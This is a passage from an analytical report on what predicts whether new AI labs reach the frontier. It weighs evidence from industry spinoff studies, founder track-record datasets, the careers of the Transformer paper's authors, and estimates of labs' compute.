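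In the car and laser industries, the rate at which firms produced spinoffs rose until the firms were about 14 years old and then declined. OpenAI turns 11 in December 2026, so it will still be younger than the age at which that rate peaked.

Klepper and Thompson built a model in which disagreement accounts for all these patterns. A firm has to choose a strategy x without knowing the best one, θ, and its value is

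v = A − (θ − x)²

where A is what it would be worth with a perfect choice. The managers each receive imperfect information about θ, and the firm adopts a weighted average of their views. In some firms one manager has better information than the others, who don't realise it. That manager leaves when the value lost, in his or her own estimate, is at least k, the cost of starting a new firm.

Suppose the manager thinks the best strategy is 8 and the firm chooses 5. The loss is (8 − 5)² = 9, and the manager leaves if k is 9 or less. If k fell to 4, a gap of 2 between the two strategies would be enough for the manager to leave. A takeover or an outside chief executive reduces the manager's influence, which widens the gap. Good firms have more spinoffs because a manager with superior information improves the firm while working there.

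The model shows that disagreement could produce the observed patterns. Klepper and Thompson assume from the start that dissidents tend to be right, so the model is not evidence that they are, and they acknowledge that the better performance of spinoffs is virtually built in. The model's most useful implication for AI is that people will leave over smaller disagreements when k is low, as it is for founders when investors will give a team hundreds of millions of dollars before it has a product.

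### Why AI founders left their labs

Several well-known departures from AI labs fit this account. Dario Amodei and other senior staff left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 after disagreeing with its leadership about how to develop powerful AI safely. Ilya Sutskever took part in the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, left the following May, and founded SSI to work on safe superintelligence without pressure to sell products. Yann LeCun's departure from Meta involved both a rejected idea and a new boss from outside. He argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta went on building them. In June 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang, the founder of another company, in charge of its AI work, and LeCun left later that year to start AMI Labs.

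Not every departure has been attributed to a quarrel. *AI labs are fragmenting because of ego clashes and commercial pressures* (Kanetkar, 2024) reports that Peter Liu left Google DeepMind with colleagues in October 2024, saying that a very good team could now get much more done with far fewer people. He was describing how starting a lab had become cheaper, and he mentioned no quarrel. Samir Kumar, an investor interviewed for the article, cited Mistral and H, two French startups with founders from DeepMind and Meta, as examples of what happens when bureaucracy frustrates researchers. This is the interpretation of an outsider whose business is funding people who leave. H soon lost three of its own cofounders, who left within four months over what it called operational differences.

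Olds and Fairchild were in decline when most of their spinoffs appeared, but OpenAI's sales were growing extremely fast when Sutskever left. Slowing growth, the last of the triggers, therefore does not explain the departures from OpenAI. SpaceX is a rocket company, so its purchase of xAI is closer to the older pattern of a buyer from another industry. It is too early to know how many of the researchers who left afterwards will found labs.

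Unlike Hudson and Uniphase, Anthropic made the same kind of product as its parent, a large language model, and became a leader by competing directly. The most successful AI spinoff so far therefore supports the idea that disagreement leads employees to found companies, but gives little support to the idea that successful spinoffs develop what their parents turned down.

We can't tell from these cases how well disagreement predicts whether someone will found a rival. Researchers often disagree with their managers and usually stay, and nobody has counted the ones who stayed.

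### Why spinoffs from good firms did better

At least three explanations could account for the link between good parent firms and good spinoffs, and they have different implications for AI. Founders may take knowledge with them. Good firms may employ better people, who would have succeeded wherever they had worked before. Or a famous employer may make it easier to raise money and hire, whatever the founder knows or can do.

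The evidence for inherited knowledge is that spinoffs resembled their parents in specific ways. Laser spinoffs usually began with a type of laser that the parent made. *Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005), the main study of the laser industry, concludes in its abstract that inherited knowledge shaped these firms from the start. In disk drives, Agarwal and colleagues found that 33% of spinoffs whose parents had been early with new drive sizes were early themselves, compared with 7% of other spinoffs. The founders may have learned from their parent firms how to bring a product to market, or pioneering firms may have hired people who were already good at it.

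A better test compares spinoffs with new ventures backed by established disk drive firms. Both groups had access to an existing firm's knowledge, and their technology was about equally good. The spinoffs still survived longer, which suggests that the founders or their independence also mattered. There were few backed ventures, though, so the comparison is fragile.

Cabral, Wang and Xu (2013), in *Competitors, Complementors, Parents and Places*, give another reason to doubt that spinoffs succeed simply by inheriting knowledge from their parents. They grouped car firms into families, each descended from a common ancestor through spinoffs. A spinoff did better when it had relatives nearby, but relatives farther away made no such difference. Knowledge that a founder brought from the parent should have been useful anywhere, so the benefit probably came from continuing contact with nearby firms.

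The largest study, *Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025), covers the whole American economy. It used patents to follow inventors between firms and identified 63,561 companies that began patenting between 1981 and 1999. It classed 18,012 of these (28%) as spinoffs because an inventor on their first patents had previously patented at another firm. After 15 years, about 36% of the spinoffs were still active, compared with 20% of the others. In addition, 803 of the spinoffs (4.5%) appeared in a database of companies listed on the stock market, compared with 736 of the 45,549 other entrants (1.6%). The likelihood ratio is 1.9, close to the 2.1 for carmakers with leading parents, although the two ratios measure different traits. The definition of a spinoff here is much looser, since the inventor may have been an early employee rather than a founder and may have come from another industry.

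Baslandze and Vardishvili also found that spinoffs produced better patents when the parent was a technological leader, even after allowing for how many patents the parent had, so size alone does not explain the link. Parents that lost an inventor to a spinoff became less innovative for a time, compared with firms that lost one to an established company. This is easier to explain if the inventor was unusually good or became a competitor than if the inventor merely copied some knowledge. But Baslandze and Vardishvili acknowledge that their study does not separate the effects of learning, selection and easier finance.

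The third explanation, status, has had the least direct testing. Agarwal and colleagues argue that investors who can't judge a new technology rely on the founder's former employer, but they had no funding data to test this. The closest data are in Klepper's *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2009), which used a trade directory to find how much capital car firms had when they entered the industry. Detroit's firms performed better because many of them both descended from leading firms and started out large. These figures can't show whether backers were paying for a famous name or for real ability.

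The status explanation is plausible for AI because funding rounds are so large and come so early. Noel Hurley, the head of an AI startup, told Kanetkar that venture capitalists look for superstars and then inflate their reputations, which makes the investment easier to sell to the next buyer. If a well-known former employer mainly provides status, it will help a lab raise its first billion dollars but do little to improve its models.

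### Detroit reconsidered

Cars provide the largest set of spinoffs with known parents. The standard account, Klepper's *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (2007), attributed Detroit's dominance to four successful early firms and their many spinoffs, and tested this mainly by how long firms survived. Pillai, in *Scaling Production*, objects that survival doesn't measure how many cars a firm made. A small company could last for decades while making few cars, and a large one could be bought at its peak and drop out of the data.

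*Scaling Production* also questions whether some of the key firms were spinoffs. The standard list includes the Dodge brothers as founders who left Ford, but they were Ford's suppliers and shareholders. According to Pillai, Detroit already led the industry in 1903 because several firms there had worked out how to manufacture cars in quantity. Klepper's own figures are consistent with an early lead, since Detroit firms had 58% of the market in 1905, when most of the leading spinoffs did not yet exist.

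The objection to using survival as a measure of success applies equally to AI, where Cohere has survived for seven years without becoming a major developer. That objection does not undermine the comparison of 11 successes in 56 with 4 in 86, which uses lists of leading makes. The doubts about classification affect the comparison only slightly. If three of the 11 were not really spinoffs, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.9. Pillai's argument is more damaging to any claim that parentage explains why some firms lead an industry, because learning to produce at scale may have mattered more.

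### How far the comparison with AI holds

The founders, funding and legal conditions of AI labs resemble those of spinoffs in these industries. The founders of successful spinoffs were usually senior engineers or managers, few of whom could finance a car or chip company themselves. Money often came from suppliers, customers and industry veterans, much as Nvidia and Google now invest in neolabs. Baslandze and Vardishvili found fewer spinoffs in states that strictly enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce them.

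The markets are less alike, because a car or laser spinoff could become a leader without beating its parent at the parent's own product. A car spinoff could sell to buyers its parent neglected, and a laser spinoff could specialise in one type of laser. Under the top-five test, an AI lab gets no credit for opening up a new market.

AI differs most from these earlier industries in the capital needed. The top capital class in Klepper's directory of car firms began at $1 million, roughly $35 million in today's money. The carmaker Hupp and the chipmaker AMD both became leading firms after starting with what Klepper and Thompson describe as minimal capital. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $35 million on compute and infrastructure about every eight hours. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI startups, told Kanetkar in 2024 that he could not see how a lab raising $100 million or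 less could compete with rivals that had their own data centres. Costs have risen a great deal since then.

In Klepper and Thompson's model the founder pays k once, but an AI lab must pay more for each new training run. Generous early funding therefore makes it easier to leave and found a lab, but not much easier to catch up. In the background section's forecast formula, a wave of departures should raise n, the number of labs still to be founded, but there is little reason to raise q, the average chance that one of them succeeds.

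## What founders' career records predict

The studies of spinoffs classified founders mainly by the firm they had left. Investors also look at founders' degrees and seniority, and at whether they have already built and sold a company. The best evidence on what these records predict comes from thousands of startups of all kinds.

### Nine thousand founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) profiles 9,000 founders, most of whom started American companies between 2010 and 2018, using only information from before each company began. A founder counts as successful if the company sold for more than $500 million, listed on the stock market at a valuation above that, or raised more than $500 million. A founder counts as a failure if the company started with $100,000 to $4 million and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years.

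By this standard, 1.9% of startups succeed. The success rate is 3.2% for startups backed by Y Combinator, a programme that gives new startups a small investment and training, and 5.6% for those backed by the leading venture capital firms. Roughly 17 of every 18 companies that even these firms back at the earliest stage therefore do not succeed.

The success rate in the dataset is much higher, at 9%, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included a larger share of the successes than of the failures. They estimate that about 45,000 American startups raised at least $100,000 in those years. At a success rate of 1.9%, about 855 would have succeeded, so the 810 successful founders in the data may represent most of the successes, while the 8,190 failures represent about a fifth of the rest. Companies with middling results, such as a sale for $200 million, seem to be in neither group. Their absence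 makes prediction easier than it is for a real investor, since clear winners probably differ more from clear failures than from companies that did fairly well.

Chen and colleagues also removed the names of founders, employers and universities so that AI models could not recognise people. They kept each university's place in a world ranking, and each employer's size and industry. The data can therefore show whether a degree from a top university predicts success, but not whether a job at Google does. When people discuss the pedigree of AI lab founders, they talk most about which companies the founders worked for.

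### Precision, recall and a worked example

Chen and colleagues asked nine language models to pick the successful founders, and scored them on two measures:

precision = successful founders picked ÷ all founders picked

recall = successful founders picked ÷ all successful founders

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the best combined score, with a precision of 29.1% and a recall of 16.2%. It picked about 450 of the 9,000 founders, of whom about 131 had succeeded, and missed the other 679 successes. DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 59.1% but found only 3% of the successes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found 69.1% of them with a precision of 12.6%, not far above the 9% expected from random picking. Precision matters more to an investor who can afford ten bets, while a government that doesn't want to be surprised by any future major developer needs high recall and would have to watch many companies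 that fail.

GPT-4o's precision would be much lower in the real market, where successes are rarer. The likelihood ratio gives a way to convert it:

odds of success in the dataset = 0.09 ÷ 0.91 = 0.099

odds for a founder GPT-4o picked = 0.291 ÷ 0.709 = 0.410

likelihood ratio = 0.410 ÷ 0.099 = 4.1

The market odds of success are 0.019 ÷ 0.981, or 0.0194. Multiplying by 4.1 gives odds of 0.079, or a probability of about 7%, so about 93 in 100 founders whose records GPT-4o rated favorably would still fail.

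The model's 7% is better than the leading venture firms' 5.6%, but the comparison favours the model. The conversion assumes that the dataset's successes and failures resemble those in the market, which is doubtful because the middle group is missing. GPT-4o was also trained on text written after many of these companies had succeeded or failed, so its predictions may reflect which industries did well. Recognition of individual founders was a smaller problem, since a model without web access identified only 1.3% of the successful founders it was tested on. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o profiles that hid little more than the founder's name, its precision rose to 45.8%, and they suspect that recognition explains most of the increase. These problems would be worse for a current model asked whether it would have backed Anthropic in 2021, because its training data covers the company's later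 success.

### Earlier exits and prestigious degrees

*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) analysed the public half of the profiles to find which parts of a founder's record predict success. The strongest predictor was an earlier exit, meaning the founder had already sold a company or taken one public. The paper gives success rates for 3,600 of the founders, and the counts below are derived from those rates.

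| Earlier exits | Founders | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,494 | 298 | 8.5% |
| One | 101 | 23 | 22.8% |
| Two | 5 | 3 | 60.0% |

The 60% figure is based on only five people, so it is very weak evidence. The figure for founders with one exit is more reliable. It implies a likelihood ratio of about 3, which would raise a founder's chance of success in the real market from 1.9% to 5.5%. A forecaster who backed only founders with one exit would do about as well as the leading venture firms.

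But that forecaster would miss most of the successful founders. Ihlamur reports that 68 of the 81 successful founders (84%) in a sample set aside for checking the model had no earlier exit. In the larger sample in the table, the share is 92%. Having no earlier exit is so common among both successes and failures that it barely lowers a founder's chances.

Among founders without an exit, those who succeeded looked almost the same as those who failed. The best single predictor, how well a founder's background fitted the startup's industry, was associated with a success rate only 1.38 times as high. Ihlamur tried more than 120 combinations of methods and features. The final model used 28 features and found 73 of the 405 successes in a fresh set of 4,500 profiles. About 33% of the founders it picked were successes. On the earlier checking sample, it had scored only slightly better than a rule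 that picked every founder with an exit and nobody else.

Ihlamur also concludes that educational prestige alone is noise, but a prestigious degree seems to be at least a weak, though unreliable, sign of success. Ihlamur's evidence is that the failures the model wrongly picked had degrees from more prestigious universities, on average, than the successes it rightly picked. But an earlier exit or a prestigious degree could each help a founder get picked, so those picked without an exit would tend to have better degrees. This is the same selection effect as in the restaurant example, and it weakens the evidence. In the 3,600 profiles, founders who combined a technical degree, a top-ten university and experience as a founder succeeded 21.6% of the time, more than twice the average. Ihlamur dropped this combination as a rule because it picked too many failures in the checking sample.

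*From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also found that education mattered little. It used data on 10,825 founders and the same $500 million threshold. The startup's list of business categories had the most influence on the model's predictions, followed by the number of founders. The founder's highest degree had about a tenth as much influence as the number of founders. Six of the seven authors had also worked on VCBench, so this is not fully independent support. The model also predicted companies' total funding with an average error below 4%, which is hard to believe if it used only early information. Successful companies often add business lines and fill in their database entries later, so some of the predictors may result from success.

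### Pedigree that helps a lab and pedigree that attracts money

As with the spinoffs, these correlations could reflect either the founders' ability or easier access to money. VCBench data cannot be used to separate the two because raising $500 million counts as success, so a trait that only impressed investors would still predict success. By that definition, Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $8 billion and released nothing, would already be a success, and Mirendil would have become one within five months of its launch.

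Research on repeat founders doesn't settle why past success predicts future success, but it does narrow the possible explanations. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Paul Gompers and three colleagues found that among founders of American companies backed by venture capital, those who had already taken a company public did so again about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders and for founders whose earlier company had failed. If practice at running a company were the main advantage, the founders who had failed should have done clearly better than the first-time founders. The remaining explanations are ability and reputation. Gompers and his colleagues found some evidence of ability, since successful founders tended to choose a good industry and a good year to start a company more than once. They also thought reputation mattered, because suppliers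 and customers commit more readily to a founder who has already succeeded.

In a field experiment for *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws sent roughly 4,500 investors on AngelList, a fundraising website, emails about 21 startups. They randomly varied whether each email included details of the founding team's background, the startup's progress with customers, or its existing investors. On average, only the details about the team made investors noticeably more likely to click through to the startup's page. Because the details were randomized, the information about the team must have caused the extra interest. Bernstein and colleagues argue that choosing startups by their teams is a sensible strategy, but the experiment measured clicks, which are not evidence that the investors judged the startups correctly.

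Investors in very large companies also seem to react to researchers' reputations. Google's shares fell more than 5% on the first trading day of the week after two of its best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) attributes the fall to their departures. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's fall is weak evidence of what the two researchers were worth.

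*The Importance of Founder Pedigree in Emerging Technologies*, an undated essay by the venture firm Compound from the time of Meta's Llama 2 model, argues that investors take pedigree too far. It accepts that the inventors of a technology may be indispensable while few other people understand it. Once the knowledge spreads, it argues, the inventors can still raise very large sums but may be no better than others at turning the technology into a business. The essay's example is the number of people who could train a model the size of GPT-4, which people had estimated at 50 to 100 and which then grew quickly. Its examples of successful outsiders are the founders of Wayve, a self-driving car company that Compound had funded, so the firm was partly defending its own strategy. The argument also applies less well to the top-five test, since the leading labs now publish much less and the knowledge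 may spread more slowly.

Some parts of a researcher's record should help a lab however much money it has. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers offer judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other good scientists. Recruiting probably depends partly on reputation, but the other two are abilities. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of his team from the startup Character.AI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). That price is better evidence of ability than a venture round would be, because Google had employed Shazeer for many years and knew his work first-hand.

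The two explanations lead to different forecasts for labs with the same funding. If pedigree works only by attracting money, two labs with $1 billion each have the same chance of becoming major developers, whoever founded them. If it also reflects ability, the lab whose founders have stronger records should do better. Among equally funded labs, those with famous founders could even do worse, because investors who overpay for fame will fund some weak teams, whereas an unknown team that raises $1 billion has probably impressed them with something else. Too few AI labs have had similar funding but founders with different records to tell which of these is true.

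### Range restriction

Another problem with comparing neolabs by their founders' records is **range restriction**. A trait that varies little within a group is not much help in ranking its members, even if it matters a great deal in the wider population. Height helps people play basketball, but it is a poor predictor of who is best on a professional team, because all the players are tall.

Suppose that eminence and success have a correlation of r among everyone who might start an AI lab, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If investors fund only a narrow group, and the spread of eminence in that group is a fraction u of the original spread, the correlation within the group is

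r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

This formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. If the correlation between eminence and success is 0.5 among all possible founders, and the spread of eminence among funded founders is a fifth as wide, the correlation among funded founders is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ √0.76, or about 0.11. Eminence would then account for 25% of the variation in success among all possible founders, but only about 1% among those with funding.

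In Ihlamur's results, the rule based on elite universities failed mostly in biotechnology and investment firms, probably because founders in those fields tend to have elite credentials whether or not they succeed.

The founders of AI labs look even more alike. Keenable's *Two founder factories*, a software-generated family tree, traces founders of 15 labs back to OpenAI, Google's AI research groups, DeepMind, Meta or Stability AI. Keenable chose the labs by hand and looked for these links, so the tree cannot show what share of all labs have them. DeepSeek, whose founder Liang Wenfeng came from a hedge fund, is an important exception.

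Suppose 38 of 40 neolabs have a founder from a leading lab, and the only neolab that succeeds is one of those 38. Then 100% of the successes and 95% of the failures (37 of 39) have such a founder. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, so learning that a neolab has such a founder barely changes its estimated chance of success.

For the same reason, applying the ratio of 4.1 from VCBench to every neolab with impressive founders would be a mistake. It would raise each lab's chance from 5% to about 18%, which is too high for 40 labs competing for five places. The 5% is already the rate for a group in which nearly every founder has a strong record. A useful measure would have to distinguish among these founders, perhaps by whether they had led the training of a frontier model or had only worked at a company that trained one.

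### The eight authors of the Transformer paper

In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The paper credits eight Google researchers as equal contributors and lists them in random order, so they share one of the best credentials in the field and make an unusually clear example. All eight have since left Google, though Noam Shazeer went back for a time.

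| Author | Founded or joined | What followed, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aidan Gomez | Co-founded Cohere, 2019 | Still chief executive; Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded Character.AI, 2021 | Returned to Google in 2024; announced move to OpenAI in June 2026 |
| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI | Nvidia hired him and the Essential AI team in June 2026 |
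| Niki Parmar | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI | Later joined Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | Co-founded Sakana AI, 2023 | Chief technology officer; Sakana builds models for Japan |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive, 2021 | Inceptive designs RNA medicines |
| Illia Polosukhin | Co-founded NEAR | NEAR began in AI and became a blockchain company |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI, 2021 | Helped develop GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1 reasoning models |

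*Attention Is All You Need* had eight authors, and seven of them became founders. The exception is Lukasz Kaiser, according to TeamDay's online profile of him. The seven founders started seven companies between them, four of which set out to build general-purpose models in some form: Cohere, Character.AI, Adept and Essential AI. None of the four was in the top five of either 2026 ranking, although Cohere probably held a place briefly in 2024. Large companies hired the leaders of Character.AI and Adept without buying either firm.

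Four cases can rule out only a very strong effect of authorship of the paper. If each company had an independent 20% chance of success, the base rate for the Seoul startups, all four would fail 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If authorship doubled that chance to 40%, all four would still fail 13% of the time. The four failures are therefore consistent with authorship having either no effect or a substantial benefit.

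Among the eight, seniority would have been a poor way to rank Gomez and Shazeer as founders, at least as judged by whether their companies lasted. Gomez was a 20-year-old intern when the paper came out, while Shazeer was already a veteran engineer. Yet Gomez's company, Cohere, is still independent and growing. It was worth about $7 billion in September 2025, and the German newspaper Handelsblatt valued the company formed by its merger with Aleph Alpha at $20 billion, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. Cohere's shareholders are due to receive about 90% of the merged company. The research firm Sacra estimates in *Cohere* that annual recurring revenue rose from $62 million at the end of 2024 to $240 million in 2025.

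Much of Cohere's rise also has little to do with who wrote the Transformer paper. Cohere had found a market in which it did not need a top-five model. Fortune (2026) describes the merger as part of an effort by smaller powers to have AI that does not depend on the United States or China. Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, has promised $600 million.

Sakana AI made a similar choice. It calls itself a frontier research company, but Firstpost groups it with companies that develop specialised or regional models instead of challenging the largest American labs directly. Investors valued it at $2.65 billion in 2025. Uszkoreit moved further away, into medicine, as did Polosukhin, into blockchains. All these founders could choose widely what to build because of their credential, and several chose something that the top-five test does not measure. A forecaster could have anticipated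 some of these choices from the founders' plans, but not from their records alone.

None of the eight co-founded the startups that launched after the paper and reached the top five, including Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic later hired Parmar, while Kaiser and Shazeer went to OpenAI. This fits Compound's suggestion that the people behind a breakthrough may be more valuable as team members than as founders. It fits equally well with the possibility that the leading labs could hire almost anyone they wanted once they were ahead.

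## Compute: what entry costs and who can catch up

Well-known founders and a large first funding round help a lab mainly by letting it buy compute and hire people who know how to use it. Whether that is enough to catch up depends on how far ahead the leaders are and how much a smaller lab can save by using its chips more efficiently.

### The economic case for few winners

An early statement of why AI might have few winners came from Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a paper about general-purpose models. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, while each extra answer costs little. The average cost of an answer is

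average cost = F ÷ q + c

where F is the fixed cost of making the model, q is the number of answers sold and c is the cost of producing one more. The lab with the most customers has the smallest F ÷ q, so it can charge less than a newcomer whose model is just as good. One model can also serve many industries with minor changes, which spreads the fixed cost further.

Vipra and Korinek added two weaker forces. The first, which they thought was minor in 2023, is that conversations with users supply training data, so a popular model can improve faster. The second is that staff are scarce, because it takes years to learn how to build a frontier model. A newcomer has to hire some people away from the leaders, and few will move to a lab that is behind without a large raise. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm could supply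 the market more cheaply than several, while competition among weaker models would be intense.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the main players identified in a 2023 forecast, still lead in December 2026. But no monopoly has formed, and two or three startups have entered the top five since May 2024.

A lab has to pay the fixed cost of training again for each new model. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train but led for only about a year, and every replacement gives rivals another chance to overtake. Answering users' queries is also expensive in total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went on serving users and half, roughly $8 billion, on research and training.

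Size still matters a great deal. That $8 billion was 61 cents for every dollar of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A lab with a tenth of the revenue would have had to spend about $6 per dollar earned to do the same amount of research. The leaders' revenue has also grown, from a combined annualized $30 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026).

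Vipra and Korinek thought compute costs in 2023 were too low to keep newcomers out for long, and that larger models would create the serious barrier. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 11 days.

### How Epoch AI estimates a lab's compute

Labs rarely publish how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate the number from electricity use, spending or chip sales. Epoch AI reports its results in H100-equivalents, each equal to the theoretical capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured in simple calculations per second.

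OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For 2025, Epoch AI adjusted the 1,900 megawatts for rounding and for the chance that the figure included cooling, which gave a median of 1,950 megawatts for the computers alone. It then divided the power among types of chip in proportion to Nvidia's sales of each about three months earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s.

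OpenAI's mix of old and new chips amounted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 million to 2.19 million), or about 890 per megawatt. Newer chips also explain why OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, from 103,000 to 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI checked its power-based estimate against a second one based on OpenAI's reported cloud bills. The second estimate was 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the first. For the end of 2024, it was about a third higher than the first.

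Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity. The estimate for the end of 2024 starts from press reports that it spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year and $6.8 billion the next, which implies spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year in between. At an assumed price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, and with 8,760 hours in a year, the number of chips is

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000

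The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. For the end of 2025, the main source is a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor is a poor source for such a figure, and this one is hard to reconcile with spending, because it would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power although Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana, which appears to serve only Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible.

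Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Lab | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

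The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI had to guess the labs' share of the total, and its interval for DeepMind runs from about a third to two-thirds of Google's working chips.

The companies that use the most compute often don't own it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its data leave out some owners and some chip manufacturers. The five labs in the table used about 6 million H100-equivalents of the roughly 16 million in operation. Smaller labs, recommendation systems and models for images or biology used much of the rest.

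A new lab has to outbid others for compute, even though there is in principle plenty to rent. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion during the year and that this was still too little to meet demand.

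### Whether the labs with most compute rank highest

For most of September 2026, the rank correlation between the five labs' compute at the end of 2025 and their places on the Artificial Analysis index was only 0.3, largely because Google DeepMind was second in compute but last of the five on the index. On 30 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, level with the best OpenAI model and 23 points above Google's previous full-size model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That raised the correlation to 0.9.

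One release can change this number so much that it is weak evidence either way. All five labs also have vast amounts of compute, so the comparison cannot show what happens to a lab with very little.

A lab can fall behind for reasons other than compute, as Google did. A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it defended its search business from ChatGPT. *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) also reports burnout and anger over a military contract. Google then rose from seventh place to the top three with a single model. A lab with little compute probably could not have recovered so fast from the same mistake.

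### Catching up from a tenth

Suppose a leader multiplies its compute by g each year and starts with R times as much as a smaller lab. To draw level in t years, the smaller lab must multiply its own compute each year by

g × R^(1/t)

If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, a lab that starts with a tenth as much must increase its compute about 8.6-fold a year (4 × 10^(1/3)) to catch up in three years. Over that period, the leader's compute grows 64-fold and the smaller lab's must grow 640-fold.

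| Smaller lab starts with | Annual growth needed if the leader grows 4× | If the leader grows 3× |
|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's compute | 5.0× | 3.8× |
| One tenth | 8.6× | 6.5× |
| One hundredth | 18.6× | 13.9× |

Fourfold annual growth in capacity is realistic for the leader. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Capacity grows faster than spending because chips also improve. By the median estimates, capacity in 2025 grew 4.5-fold at OpenAI, 5.7-fold at Anthropic and 3.8-fold at Google DeepMind. None of them grew 8.6-fold, the rate that a lab with one tenth of the leader's capacity would need for three years in a row to catch up, although it is easier to grow fast from a small base.

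A tenth of what Anthropic was spending in late 2026 is about $4 billion a year, and most neolabs would start with far less than that.

The leaders cannot keep quadrupling their compute every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, while the world total was tripling each year. If the two had 20% and kept quadrupling, they would have about 80% within five years, and after that chip production would limit their growth. Slower growth would make them easier to catch, but only if smaller labs could get chips while two companies were using most of them.

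A lab can be in the top five without matching the leading labs' compute. SpaceXAI was fourth on the September index after ending 2025 with about a third of OpenAI's compute. Chinese labs have done well with much less. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Z.AI was sixth on the index the following September. Moonshot was fifth, though no comparable estimate of its compute exists.

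### Inventing, copying and distilling

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how a lab could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. It considers inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger ones. If they can all use a method that halves the compute needed for training, the leaders still have ten times as much compute.

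Small labs do invent important methods. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running (MLA) and a way to train models by trial and error with less compute (GRPO). Having few chips pushes researchers to look for savings, and risky experiments are less expensive when training runs are small. But Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably invent faster. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas, and some inventions, including the Transformer, save more compute at larger scale. The leaders also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the ratio is about two to one.

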